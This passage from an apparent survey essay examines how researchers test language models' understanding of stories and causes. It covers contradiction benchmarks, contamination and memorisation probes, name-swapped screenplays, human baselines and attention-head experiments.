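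One objection is that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, so GPT-3.5 may have failed to infer that a person can see through plastic even if it could predict how people act on their beliefs. A tester could add a sentence saying that the person sees the popcorn through the bag. If the model then answered correctly, its earlier error would have come from failing to infer what the person could see rather than from failing to reason about beliefs.

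Models that reason before answering handle these changes better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), they failed completely on only two kinds of alteration. In one, a flower is moved without a character called Adu knowing. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would fit one. The paper argues that a reader has to picture the scene to see why this version is different. Claude's description suggests that it recognised a familiar plot and missed the detail that mattered. These explanations are compatible, because a model that can't picture the difference can rely only on the familiar plot.

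A model may answer a question about a false belief correctly without using any mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that a model handles false beliefs partly with general mechanisms that it also uses for out-of-date photographs.

### Writing stories without contradictions

If noticing contradictions is evidence of understanding, avoiding them might be too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of this, ConStory-Bench, in *Lost in Stories*. Models wrote stories from 2,000 prompts, with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words for most stories. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for contradictions in plot and timeline, characters, setting, factual details and style, and had to quote the conflicting passages. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5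 with reasoning did best at 0.113, or about one detected error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the worst model scored 3.664.

Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker, o4-mini, found only 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it misses natural errors at the same rate, GPT-5's true figure would be about 0.18 (0.113 × 0.88 / 0.55). Two professional writers found only 171 of the planted errors, but they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their result is a poor measure of what careful readers can do.

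The choice of judge also greatly affects the scores. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended ConStory-Bench, used a different judge, and measured 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly fifty times the figure for GPT-5. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the new judge probably reports far more errors. Wan and Chen also found that judges miss more errors in long texts. For one writing system, the measured error rate fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, although the writing hadn't improved. They therefore had the judge report only errors that surfaced in about the last 10,000 words, checked against everything before them.

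A system that writes 9,000 words with almost no contradictions must keep its earlier facts available in some form, and simple word associations would hardly be enough to do that. But a story can be consistent even if none of its events causes another. Anna's shop can burn down, her brother can buy a hat and it can rain all week without any contradiction. A vague story is also less likely to contradict itself than a detailed one, because it states fewer facts.

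Notes kept outside the story can also improve the score. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Flash maintain a list of what each character knows and wants, what has happened, and which promises to the reader are still unfulfilled. Its errors fell from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words without any change to the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the list cut errors from 8.0 to 6.8, and a plain running summary cut them slightly further, to 6.7. A consistency score therefore reflects the whole test setup, so a reviewer would need to know what notes the system kept.

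Some individual inconsistencies are better evidence about causal understanding than error totals are. Ahuja and colleagues asked models to summarise fairy tales, including one in which a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary kept the sleep and the chase but left out the waking that connected them, so the dragon seems to give chase in his sleep. The study's automatic detector reported errors in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate of any model tested. It also reported errors in 31% of the original tales, so many of its reports were probably false alarms.

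### The price of a known answer

Stories that state every cause outright tend to read oddly. In one of Yamin and colleagues' reversed stories, a sting of rejection "ignited a fire within her" in three sentences in a row, because the model repeated the previous link each time it added a new one. Length is also limited, and even the longer FlawedFictions stories stop at 4,000 words. Whole novels avoid both problems, but nobody has written down their causal plan in advance.

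Using models to build the stories also limits which errors a test can contain. Before people saw a FlawedFictions contradiction, GPT-4o had to recognise it when shown which lines had been altered. Contradictions too subtle for GPT-4o even with that help never reached the test, so the remaining items may be too easy to separate the strongest models of 2026.

Contradictions can also be deliberate. Anna's story first leads the reader to blame her rival and later reveals that the stove was the cause. A writer may also have a narrator insist that he is calm while he smashes plates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake, and that their test covers only English fiction in Western traditions.

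FlawedFictions treats harmless slips and serious ones alike. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in the next, and the mysteries work just as well. The wolf's lack of an evident reason to spare Little Red Riding Hood when they first meet matters more, because the rest of the plot depends on him sparing her. Judging how much an error matters requires a view of the story's purpose. These tests leave out that judgment, along with theme and irony, because reasonable readers disagree about them and a tester can't set the answer beforehand.

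## Texts and tasks the system has not seen

Published novels avoid the stilted prose of stories built around a plan, but a model's training data may already contain the novel, a study guide that explains the characters' motives, and thousands of student essays. If the model correctly explains why Ahab hunts the whale, its answer may not depend on the copy of *Moby-Dick* in the prompt at all. Contamination therefore includes prior exposure to source texts as well as to test items and their answers.

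### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a model would get a share a of the items right by working them out, and it remembers the answers to a share c. If the remembered items are as hard as the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × a.

A model that answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly and has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%, ten points too high. A model that answers 90% of unfamiliar questions correctly gains only 2.5 points from memorizing the same share, so contamination also narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

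A model can have seen a book in training even if the questions about it are new. A closed-book test, in which the model answers without the text, gives a first estimate of how much this helps. In *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about full-length novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.4% right without the books and 79.6% with them, so most of its success with the books must have come from the text. But memory may contribute more than the 10.4%, because a model that can't recall a minor character's motive from the question alone may recall it once the right scene is in the prompt.

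Testers have four main defences: using material newer than the training data, keeping the items private, changing the characters' names, and checking whether the model has memorised the text. Each has weaknesses. Developers don't always give an exact date for the end of training. Private items stop being private when a tester sends them to a developer's servers, a concern Zečević and colleagues raised about their chain questions. Leaks of this general kind have led developers to retire some coding benchmarks.

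### Five probes for memory

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, needed stories that six current models could not know. They stop a story partway, have a model play the characters from there, and compare the result with the author's own continuation, so a model that remembered the ending would spoil the experiment. They chose twenty short stories that magazines had published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts. Some of the models were themselves only a few months old, so a 2026 publication date guaranteed little. The researchers therefore ran five probes on every model in September 2026 or earlier:

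1. The model reads the first 300 words and has to identify the work.
2. It reads a 50-word passage with one character's name hidden and has to fill in the name.
3. It reads 60 words and has to continue with the exact next words. The researchers measure how many four-word runs match the original, and the longest match.
4. It gets the title and a summary of the opening situation and has to predict the ending.
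5. It gets the title, author and magazine and has to show whether it knows the story.

The researchers kept a story only if no probe on any model gave evidence that the model had memorized it. Several probes flagged possible memorization, but after checking each case by hand, the researchers attributed the flags to easily guessed names, the scene headings that drama scripts repeat, and technical faults that disappeared on a second run. They replaced one story because any model could guess its hidden names.

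Hand checking is reasonable here, but it depends on the judgment of researchers who wanted to keep their stories. A more reliable method is to run the same probes on texts the model can't have seen, which measures how often it guesses correctly by luck.

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested systems on books from 2024, and accuracy was close to zero. Their main material was passages from twenty well-known English novels, in the original and in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published version of any of the books.

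| | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o names the book and author | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o fills in a hidden character name | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% |
| Average model names the book and author | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| The same, with the character's name hidden | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Translating an old novel doesn't make it new to a model. GPT-4o usually recognised a book translated into Tahitian, even though no Tahitian translation had previously existed for it to memorise. Reading the text aloud doesn't help much either, since an audio version of GPT-4o identified up to 75.5% of spoken excerpts.

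Much of the recognition depended on names. In the new translations, hiding a single name cut the average recognition rate from 36.5% to 6.7%, but in English it only halved the rate. These passages were about 65 tokens long, and a whole novel contains far more clues.

Recognising a book is also easier than recalling its contents. GPT-4o identified over 90% of the English books but filled in fewer than 40% of the hidden names. A model that recognises a book can draw on any summaries of it in its training data, so recognition alone makes a test suspect. All of the models in *OWL* date from 2025 or earlier.

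Failing to find a text in a model's memory is weaker evidence than finding it, because an ordinary probe can miss text the model has memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that after further training, models reproduced several times as much of some copyrighted novels as before.

### Changing the names

The *OWL* figures suggest that replacing names should help, at least a little, but an earlier result was discouraging. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from a benchmark whose makers had replaced the main names in published novels. The model recognised the novels and pointed out which names had changed.

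*STAGE* (2026) measures the effect of names using 151 film screenplays, each in two versions that differ only in names specific to the film. Four models answered 5,010 questions about how events and characters develop across scenes, once with excerpts from the script and once with only the question.

| Model | Excerpts, original names | Excerpts, changed names | Question only, original names | Question only, changed names |
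|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 61.2% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 60.8% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 61.8% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8% | 61.4% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

With excerpts, two models did slightly worse under the new names and two did slightly better. GPT-5.5 had the largest change, a drop of 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.75 to a gain of 0.15. Without excerpts, all four did worse, by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but all four intervals also include zero.

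Such small effects may mean that the models rely on the script and hardly use what they remember of the film, or that they recognise the film from its plot despite the new names. *STAGE* does not settle which explanation is right, but an example in the paper makes the second harder to dismiss. In *August: Osage County*, the renaming turns Barbara into Clara Ford and Violet Weston into Vivian Weston. This keeps the family's original surname, and the sample answer still uses Beverly, the name of Violet's husband. If other scripts also keep some original names, the comparison understates how much names contribute.

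Models may also have inferred some of the correct question-only answers from the wording of the questions, as with the answer options in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. One sample question asks how Clara goes from trying to stabilise the family crisis to seizing control of the house and finally breaking with Vivian. A model that has never heard of the film could restate this as an answer and get much of it right.

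### Claims about recent novels

Karpinska and colleagues combined two of the defences, new books and private items, in a test called NoCha. They asked readers which novels they had recently finished, then paid most of them to write pairs of claims about those books, one true and one false. The test has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics.

One pair of claims on the NoCha project's page concerns Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She can't because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison. No sentence about keys and portals shows which claim is true, so a reader has to connect the claims with what the object turns out to be.

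The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%. To check the claims, the researchers hired other readers of the same books, who agreed with 148 of 152 labels.

In mid-2024, GPT-4o scored 55.8%, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. Every model with downloadable weights scored below 25%, which probably means these models often gave both claims the same label. The scores do not all cover the same books, since GPT-4o could process only the shorter ones and Gemini refused to answer in nearly half of cases, probably because of copyright filters. On the 354 pairs that all the leading models attempted, GPT-4o still scored highest, at 58.2%.

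The researchers sorted 121 pairs by how much of the book a reader needs to judge them, which gives a more useful test of understanding. Models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book. Differences in contamination are unlikely to explain the gap, because both kinds of pair concern the same recent novels. Models also gave inaccurate explanations for some claims they had labelled correctly, so even their correct answers may overstate how much they understood.

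A novel from early 2023 could have been in the training data of a model released in May 2024, so the books weren't equally new to every model. The bigger limitation is that all of these models have since had several successors, and an outsider can't simply rerun the test on newer ones because the researchers have released only a sample about classic novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.6% on *SagaScale* suggests that models got much better at answering questions about novels within a year, but the numbers aren't comparable because the two tests have different questions and scoring.

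### Keeping track over a whole book

In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) instead used forty novels old enough to be out of copyright. They gave seven models from early 2025 three tasks: summarise the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

Without a human answer key, the researchers had each model process the chapters one by one, joined those answers, and measured how similar they were to the model's answer for the whole book, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). As in Lin and colleagues' consistency check, a model's score does not drop if it makes the same mistake both times.

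Performance was similar across models up to 64,000 tokens, or about 49,000 words, then fell. For Gemma 3, a small Google model, the summary score dropped from 0.66 to 0.16 in the next length group. The paper concludes that no model kept a stable understanding beyond that point, but results varied by task. GPT-4.1's summary scores held steady at 0.80 to 0.82 at every length, while its score for characters' locations never rose above 0.27 and fell to 0.09 on the longest books. All seven models did badly at tracking locations, a task that is closer to following a story than summarising is.

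Hamilton and colleagues also ran the tasks with only the title and author, to test whether the models remembered the novels. The location scores fell to nearly zero, as they should. But the summary scores fell by only about a third, which would still leave them well above the 0.24 to 0.29 that two unrelated summaries get. The time estimates were as good without the book as with it, so they can't count as evidence of reading. The researchers call these results limited evidence of memorisation, which seems too mild for the summaries.

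*STAGE* has newer results on a similar ability. Models read a script in stages and update a description of one character's goals, knowledge and relationships. GPT-5.5 covered 74.5% of what was true of the character at each point when it started from a correct description of the previous stage, and 72.1% when it started from its own. Its errors were mostly omissions, since only about 0.4% of its claims about the character's current state contradicted the script. It had more trouble with the order of events. On questions where it had every scene it needed, it answered 72.9% correctly overall but only 48.9% of those about time. Changing the names had no reliable effect on the character descriptions.

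### News from after training

Recent news can supply unseen material for causal questions, as recent novels do for the questions in NoCha. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and *Guardian* articles published from January to April 2024, as described in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The training data of the four models they tested ended in August 2023 at the latest. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, which include a short background text and ask for the cause or effect of something in an article. The team compared the models' results with those on three earlier tests.

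| Test | Source material | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | early 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | early 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

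Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training and can't reason their way to new causal facts. They attribute the drop mainly to the newness of the articles and say that scores fall steadily as the material gets newer. But three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. The easy and hard sets come from the same articles, so they are equally new, yet Claude scored 6.6 points lower on the hard one. How the questions are written evidently matters a good deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo also missed more than a quarter of the easy questions, which it had written itself, so the answer key may contain errors.

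Chi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to try to confirm that the articles were new. This method averages how unlikely the least likely words in a text are, according to a model. Text from the training data should get a lower value, because the model predicts it better, but the team mistakenly treats low values as a sign of new material. CausalProbe's values are lower than COPA's, perhaps only because connected news prose is easier to predict than COPA's isolated sentences. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models had not seen the articles.

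Since 2024, models have become much better at some causal tasks. In *CausalDS*, a July 2026 test of agents that analyse data, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% on one group of tasks, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. That test has little in common with CausalProbe's questions about news articles, but the improvement is a reason not to assume that CausalProbe's scores describe current systems.

### Comparing old items with new ones

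Suppose a model gets 90% right on 500 old items and 82% on 200 new ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.030.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 14 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of new items. With 500 new items and the same scores, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 12.

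The calculation does not show what caused the gap. Contamination might produce a gap of eight points, but harder questions would too, as CausalProbe's two sets illustrate. New texts may also depend on new facts. A question about why a firm moved its factory in 2026 may involve a tariff that the model has no information about, and a system with excellent causal judgment would then do worse for lack of background knowledge.

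One check is to test an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. Contamination can't help it with the old items, so any gap in its scores must have another cause. If it scores 76% on the old set and 70% on the new one, difficulty could account for 6 of the 8 points, and the remaining 2 are well within the margin of error. People who have seen neither set can serve as the same check. The tester should also match the length of the texts, the number of answer options and the instructions to the writers across the two sets.

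The cleanest solution is to write 700 items at one time and keep a random 200 private from the start. The two sets then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the confidence interval already accounts for. If a later model does much better on the 500 public items, they have likely leaked. The comparison can't show whether the books themselves have leaked, because both sets are about the same texts.

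New test items may also be too familiar if they come from the same generator as the training items. Clarke and colleagues' small models learned to answer CLadder questions after training on other questions from the same generator, and they would presumably have done as well on questions generated after their training.

### Learning unknown rules by acting

A test can also withhold the rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive environments where it must work out how things behave by acting and watching what changes.

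Unlike a reader, such a system can intervene. Suppose a light is on whenever a door is open. Watching doesn't reveal whether the light opens the door, the door switches on the light, or a hidden lever does both. If the system switches on the light and the door stays shut, it can rule out that the light opens the door.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which people could solve every environment and the leading models at the time scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November 2026 with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

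Both standard scores are strong evidence that current models can discover how an unfamiliar world works by experimenting in it. Remembered facts about medicine or weather don't help there, and neither does assuming that whatever comes first is the cause, because the system's next move would expose the mistake. But Astra gained almost 30 points from a different setup, so the 100% can't be credited to the model alone. Developers also had eight months to learn what kind of puzzle to expect, and general strategies for exploring such puzzles may have improved along with the ability to infer causes.

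Very little of this carries over to stories. A reader of a novel can't test whether the stove caused a fire by rerunning the night with the stove turned off. The evidence is fixed, the narrator may mislead, and many of the causes are beliefs and wishes that the text never states. A system could master every environment in ARC-AGI-3 without having to judge why a character lied.

### New stories with familiar plots

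A model can't recall an item it has never seen, but it may still guess the answer from how similar items usually go. For example, the murderer in a detective novel published yesterday may be a helpful family friend, as in many earlier novels. A model that names the friend may have inferred the answer from the clues or from this common plot.

Zhang and colleagues screened their drama scripts to exclude stories the models already knew. Models could predict some of the endings, but the researchers kept those scripts, reasoning that an ending that follows the conventions of its genre is not evidence of memory. That was right for their purpose, but in a test of understanding, a model could use those conventions to predict the ending without following the story.

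On NoCha, models did substantially worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds. This suggests that familiarity may matter, since expectations from ordinary life and ordinary novels help less with such books. But these books are also harder for a reader who relies only on the text, which could also explain the drop.

To test whether a model follows the clues or relies on genre conventions, a tester could commission new mystery stories in pairs. In one version the clues point to the family friend, and in the other they point just as clearly to the inspector. A model that follows the clues should do about equally well on both, while one that relies on the genre should keep naming the friend as the culprit.

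## How people do on the same tests

People also guess the murderer from the conventions of detective fiction. A model that named the family friend in both versions of a mystery would have missed the clues, but many readers might miss them too. Likewise, a model's score may drop after a rewording because the model relied on the old wording, or because the new wording made the question harder for everyone, as removing the nouns probably did in *Caliper*. Giving people the same altered questions helps to show which explanation is right.

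### Altered questions for people and models

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT models the same altered questions. In one task, both had to choose which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. The right story often matched the third story sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote it to remove that cue. Accuracy then fell from 86% to 72% for GPT-4 and from 78% to 70% for people. Without the human results, GPT-4's drop would look like evidence that it had used the cue. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

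Two changes to the tests lowered GPT-4's scores but not people's, which strengthens the case against GPT-4. GPT-4 got all 18 stories right when the correct option came first and only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. In a set of number puzzles, moving the blank square from its usual corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%. People went from 72% to 77%, so the altered puzzles were no harder for them.

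Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), used human scores to confirm that their altered puzzles were valid. The puzzles asked for the next step in a pattern of letters from a scrambled alphabet, which people could manage but GPT-3 could not. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that language models can solve such puzzles, and that the failures were partly due to poor counting. They found that a version of GPT-4 that could run code matched or beat people on several types of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to know that "b" is the sixth letter of a scrambled alphabet to see which letter follows it. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

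### Content effects in human reasoning

People reason better about some topics than others, even when the logic is identical. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people don't turn over the 7, although a vowel on the other side would break the rule. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. People also tend to accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable, such as "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers."

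*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported similar effects in models. The effects have since become very small in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared arguments whose logic agreed with intuition with arguments whose logic contradicted it. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% on the first kind and 35.2% on the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100.0% and 98.6%.

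In the barn story, learning that the lamp fell makes lightning a less likely explanation of the fire. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do it only weakly. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested do it strongly, and that changing the content barely affected newer, larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. People may be allowing for causes that the question leaves out, which would make part of their "bias" reasonable. For example, a storm could bring both lightning and the wind that knocked over the lamp, so the fallen lamp would also be evidence of lightning.

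### Everyday scenes

Studdiford and Lupyan (October 2026) make the most direct comparison of people and models on everyday causal reasoning. They wrote 433 short scenes about heat, breakage, movement and direction. Each scene left either the outcome or the cause blank and offered two possible answers. They gave 142 people recruited online 55 scenes each, and gave 46 models all 433.

People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored only 61%, but its pattern of right and wrong answers matched the human pattern better than any other model's did.

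Changing a word or two often led people and models to make the same error. The last column shows the answer that Gemma 3 27B, an older Google model, preferred.

| Scene | Right answer | People who chose it | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | warmer | 85% | warmer |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets … | colder | 31% | warmer |
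| The soup is on the … Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% | stove |
| Ali is behind the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | moves | 100% | moves |
| Ali is in the wagon. Ali pushes on the wagon. The wagon … | doesn't move | 25% | moves |

Each scene had only about 18 human answers, so these percentages are rough. The 31% is probably 5 of 16 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 56%.

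In a follow-up that changed only the object, 79% of people said coffee on a table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such swaps, and its answers correlated moderately with people's (0.40).

Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people to check whether the errors were careless slips. They had these people retry the questions they had missed and justify their answers. People often repeated the error and defended it. The researchers report that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.84 times as likely. That figure is hard to interpret, because if people retried only the questions they had missed, there were no right first answers to compare with. The repeated errors make pure guessing unlikely, but a person who understands a question differently from its author will also give the same "wrong" answer twice.

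### Debatable and mistaken answers

The soup question can easily be read another way. "Colder" is right only if the soup starts out hot, which isn't stated. Readers may also assume that a stove appears in a story because somebody is about to cook on it. The instructions asked for "the most likely word/phrase" to fill the blank, which invites people to guess what the writer had in mind. Stew suggests cooking more strongly than a cup of coffee does, so this could explain much of the difference in people's answers to the two. In another scene, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close to him, and the official answer is that it stays close, but only about 10% of people agreed.

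Some of the official answers are wrong. In one scene, Milwaukee is south of Mark and Mark goes west, which puts him northwest of Milwaukee. The options are northeast and southeast, and the answer key has northeast. Another version asks which way Mark went to end up northeast of the city. About 73% of people chose east, which is correct but doesn't match the key. At least five of the roughly 220 scenes printed in the paper have faults like these. Correcting them would raise the human average by less than half a point, so they don't explain the 71%, but a low human score on a particular scene can result from an error in the test.

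Some real errors remain, even on scenes that aren't ambiguous. If a box is east of Ali and he turns around, the box is still east of him, yet only 36% of people chose that answer. People may still be able to work this out. They were doing 55 scenes in a row for pay, and the researchers removed only those who failed attention checks or averaged less than a second per response. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning, at greater length on the scenes people found harder. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that a person who makes such an error can recognize it on reflection. They didn't test how many would do so with more time, a sketch or a bonus for accuracy, so the 71% measures quick judgments and is weak evidence of what people can do when they are careful.

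### Switching off parts of the models

The second half of the study asks what inside the models produces the human-like answers. Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, components that carry information between the words of a text. For each scene they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as moving a painting from in front of Ali to behind him. Three others changed only the content, such as turning the painting into a vase. They then ran the model on the original scene, replaced one head's output with its output from a variant, and measured the change in

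LD = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer),

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. If content changes moved LD more than relation changes did, they classed the head as content-sensitive. If relation changes moved it more, the head was structure-sensitive.

Gemma 4 12B had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. The outputs of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which scenes people would get right. Switching off these heads weakened the match between the model's answers and people's quickly, while switching off structure-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. Tests on 15 models showed the same overall pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday causal reasoning probably also relies heavily on pattern matching.

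The experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive heads matter for the match, but weaker evidence about why. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt the later layers, and the randomly chosen heads were not matched for layer. A head that responds to "stew" may also carry facts needed for sound reasoning, such as the fact that people usually eat stew hot.

The models most like people were not the most accurate. The study did not examine the internals of GPT-5.2, and we can't learn how one model reaches 87% from the attention heads of another that scores 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the best models have learned when to form useful abstractions, but this is a conjecture.

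### Whether the standard for machines is too high

Defenders of language models can use these results to argue that critics ask more of machines than of people. *Language Models as Models of Language* borrows the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for this, "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic does this by blaming a person's mistake on tiredness but treating the same mistake by a model as proof that it can't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that applying the critic's standard to people too would show that they don't "really reason" either.

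People make some of the same mistakes as models, so a few odd errors don't show that a model has no causal understanding at all. This argument covers only the errors that people share, and people don't share GPT-4's preference for the first option. Sharing an error with people also doesn't show that a model understands. Someone who thinks the box has moved because Ali turned around hasn't used the relevant fact, and neither has a model that gives the same answer. A hospital that wants a system to find the causes of accidents needs to know how often the system will be wrong, and knowing that tired staff make similar mistakes is only partly reassuring.

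### Whether shared errors mean shared mechanisms

Critics reply that two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up which answers people tend to give without arriving at them in the same way. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, note that a system could reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal representations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, point out that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Showing that content-sensitive heads produce an error in Gemma therefore doesn't show that anything similar produces it in a person. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can switch off a model's heads but have no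 equivalent experiment on people.

The critics' reply seems right about mechanisms, but it doesn't refute the behavioural finding that people's answers changed with details that shouldn't matter. That finding is enough to undermine any test that treats such changes as specific to machines.

### Rules for a human baseline

A human baseline, the score people get on a test, is useful only if people and models took much the same test. Many reports omit the details needed to check this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

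People should answer the same items as the models, including the altered versions, because a baseline on the original questions can't show whether the alteration made them harder. Their answers also help check the answer key. Ying and colleagues had 117 people judge items from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral matters, and on average people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, which is below chance. When people disagree with the key that much, the tester should recheck the question before concluding that the people or the model got it wrong.

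Time and aids should match as well. If the model can reason at length or run code, people should have time to think, and paper or a computer. If people must answer at once, the model should too. An exact match is impossible, since a model can read a novel in seconds, so the report should state the time and aids each side had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to describe the resources people had and any differences between the human test and the AI one. It also asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.

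The choice of human participants depends on the claim. Online workers answering quickly are a reasonable sample for a claim about everyday snap judgments. Nine English students, as in FlawedFictions, can support a modest claim about attentive readers of short stories. A developer that claims its system analyses plots as well as a professional editor needs to compare it with professional editors, paid properly and given as much time as they would normally spend on a manuscript.

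## Evidence from inside the models

A model could match professional editors on a test but reach its answers differently, and its behaviour may not reveal how. GPT-5.5's high CLadder scores, for example, could come from causal reasoning, learned patterns or both. New questions can narrow the possibilities but, in Block's view, never determine which is right. Researchers with access to a model's internal values can also check whether it stores the facts of a story and whether its answers depend on them. Asking the model to write out the chain of events, as Yamin and colleagues did, cannot replace this check because the chain is only another answer.

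### Reading, changing and predicting

A language model turns each chunk of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents whom Anna blames for the fire in her shop. They can collect three kinds of evidence, each stronger than the last.

1. **Read it out.** They run the model on many similar stories and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict the blamed person from the activations. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain the information.
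2. **Change it.** They alter or remove that part of the activations. If the model's answers change, the model was using something in that part.
3. **Predict the change.** They work out beforehand what each alteration should do. If they switch the blame from the rival to the brother, the model should answer that Anna breaks with her brother. It should still answer that the stove caused the fire.

Reading information from a model's activations with a probe is weak evidence on its own, because a model can contain information without using it. The activations also carry the words of the story, so a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a probe can read several descriptions of a situation from the activations, it can't show which one the model relies on. Results also depend on which description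 the researcher looks for. In the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

### Removing story features

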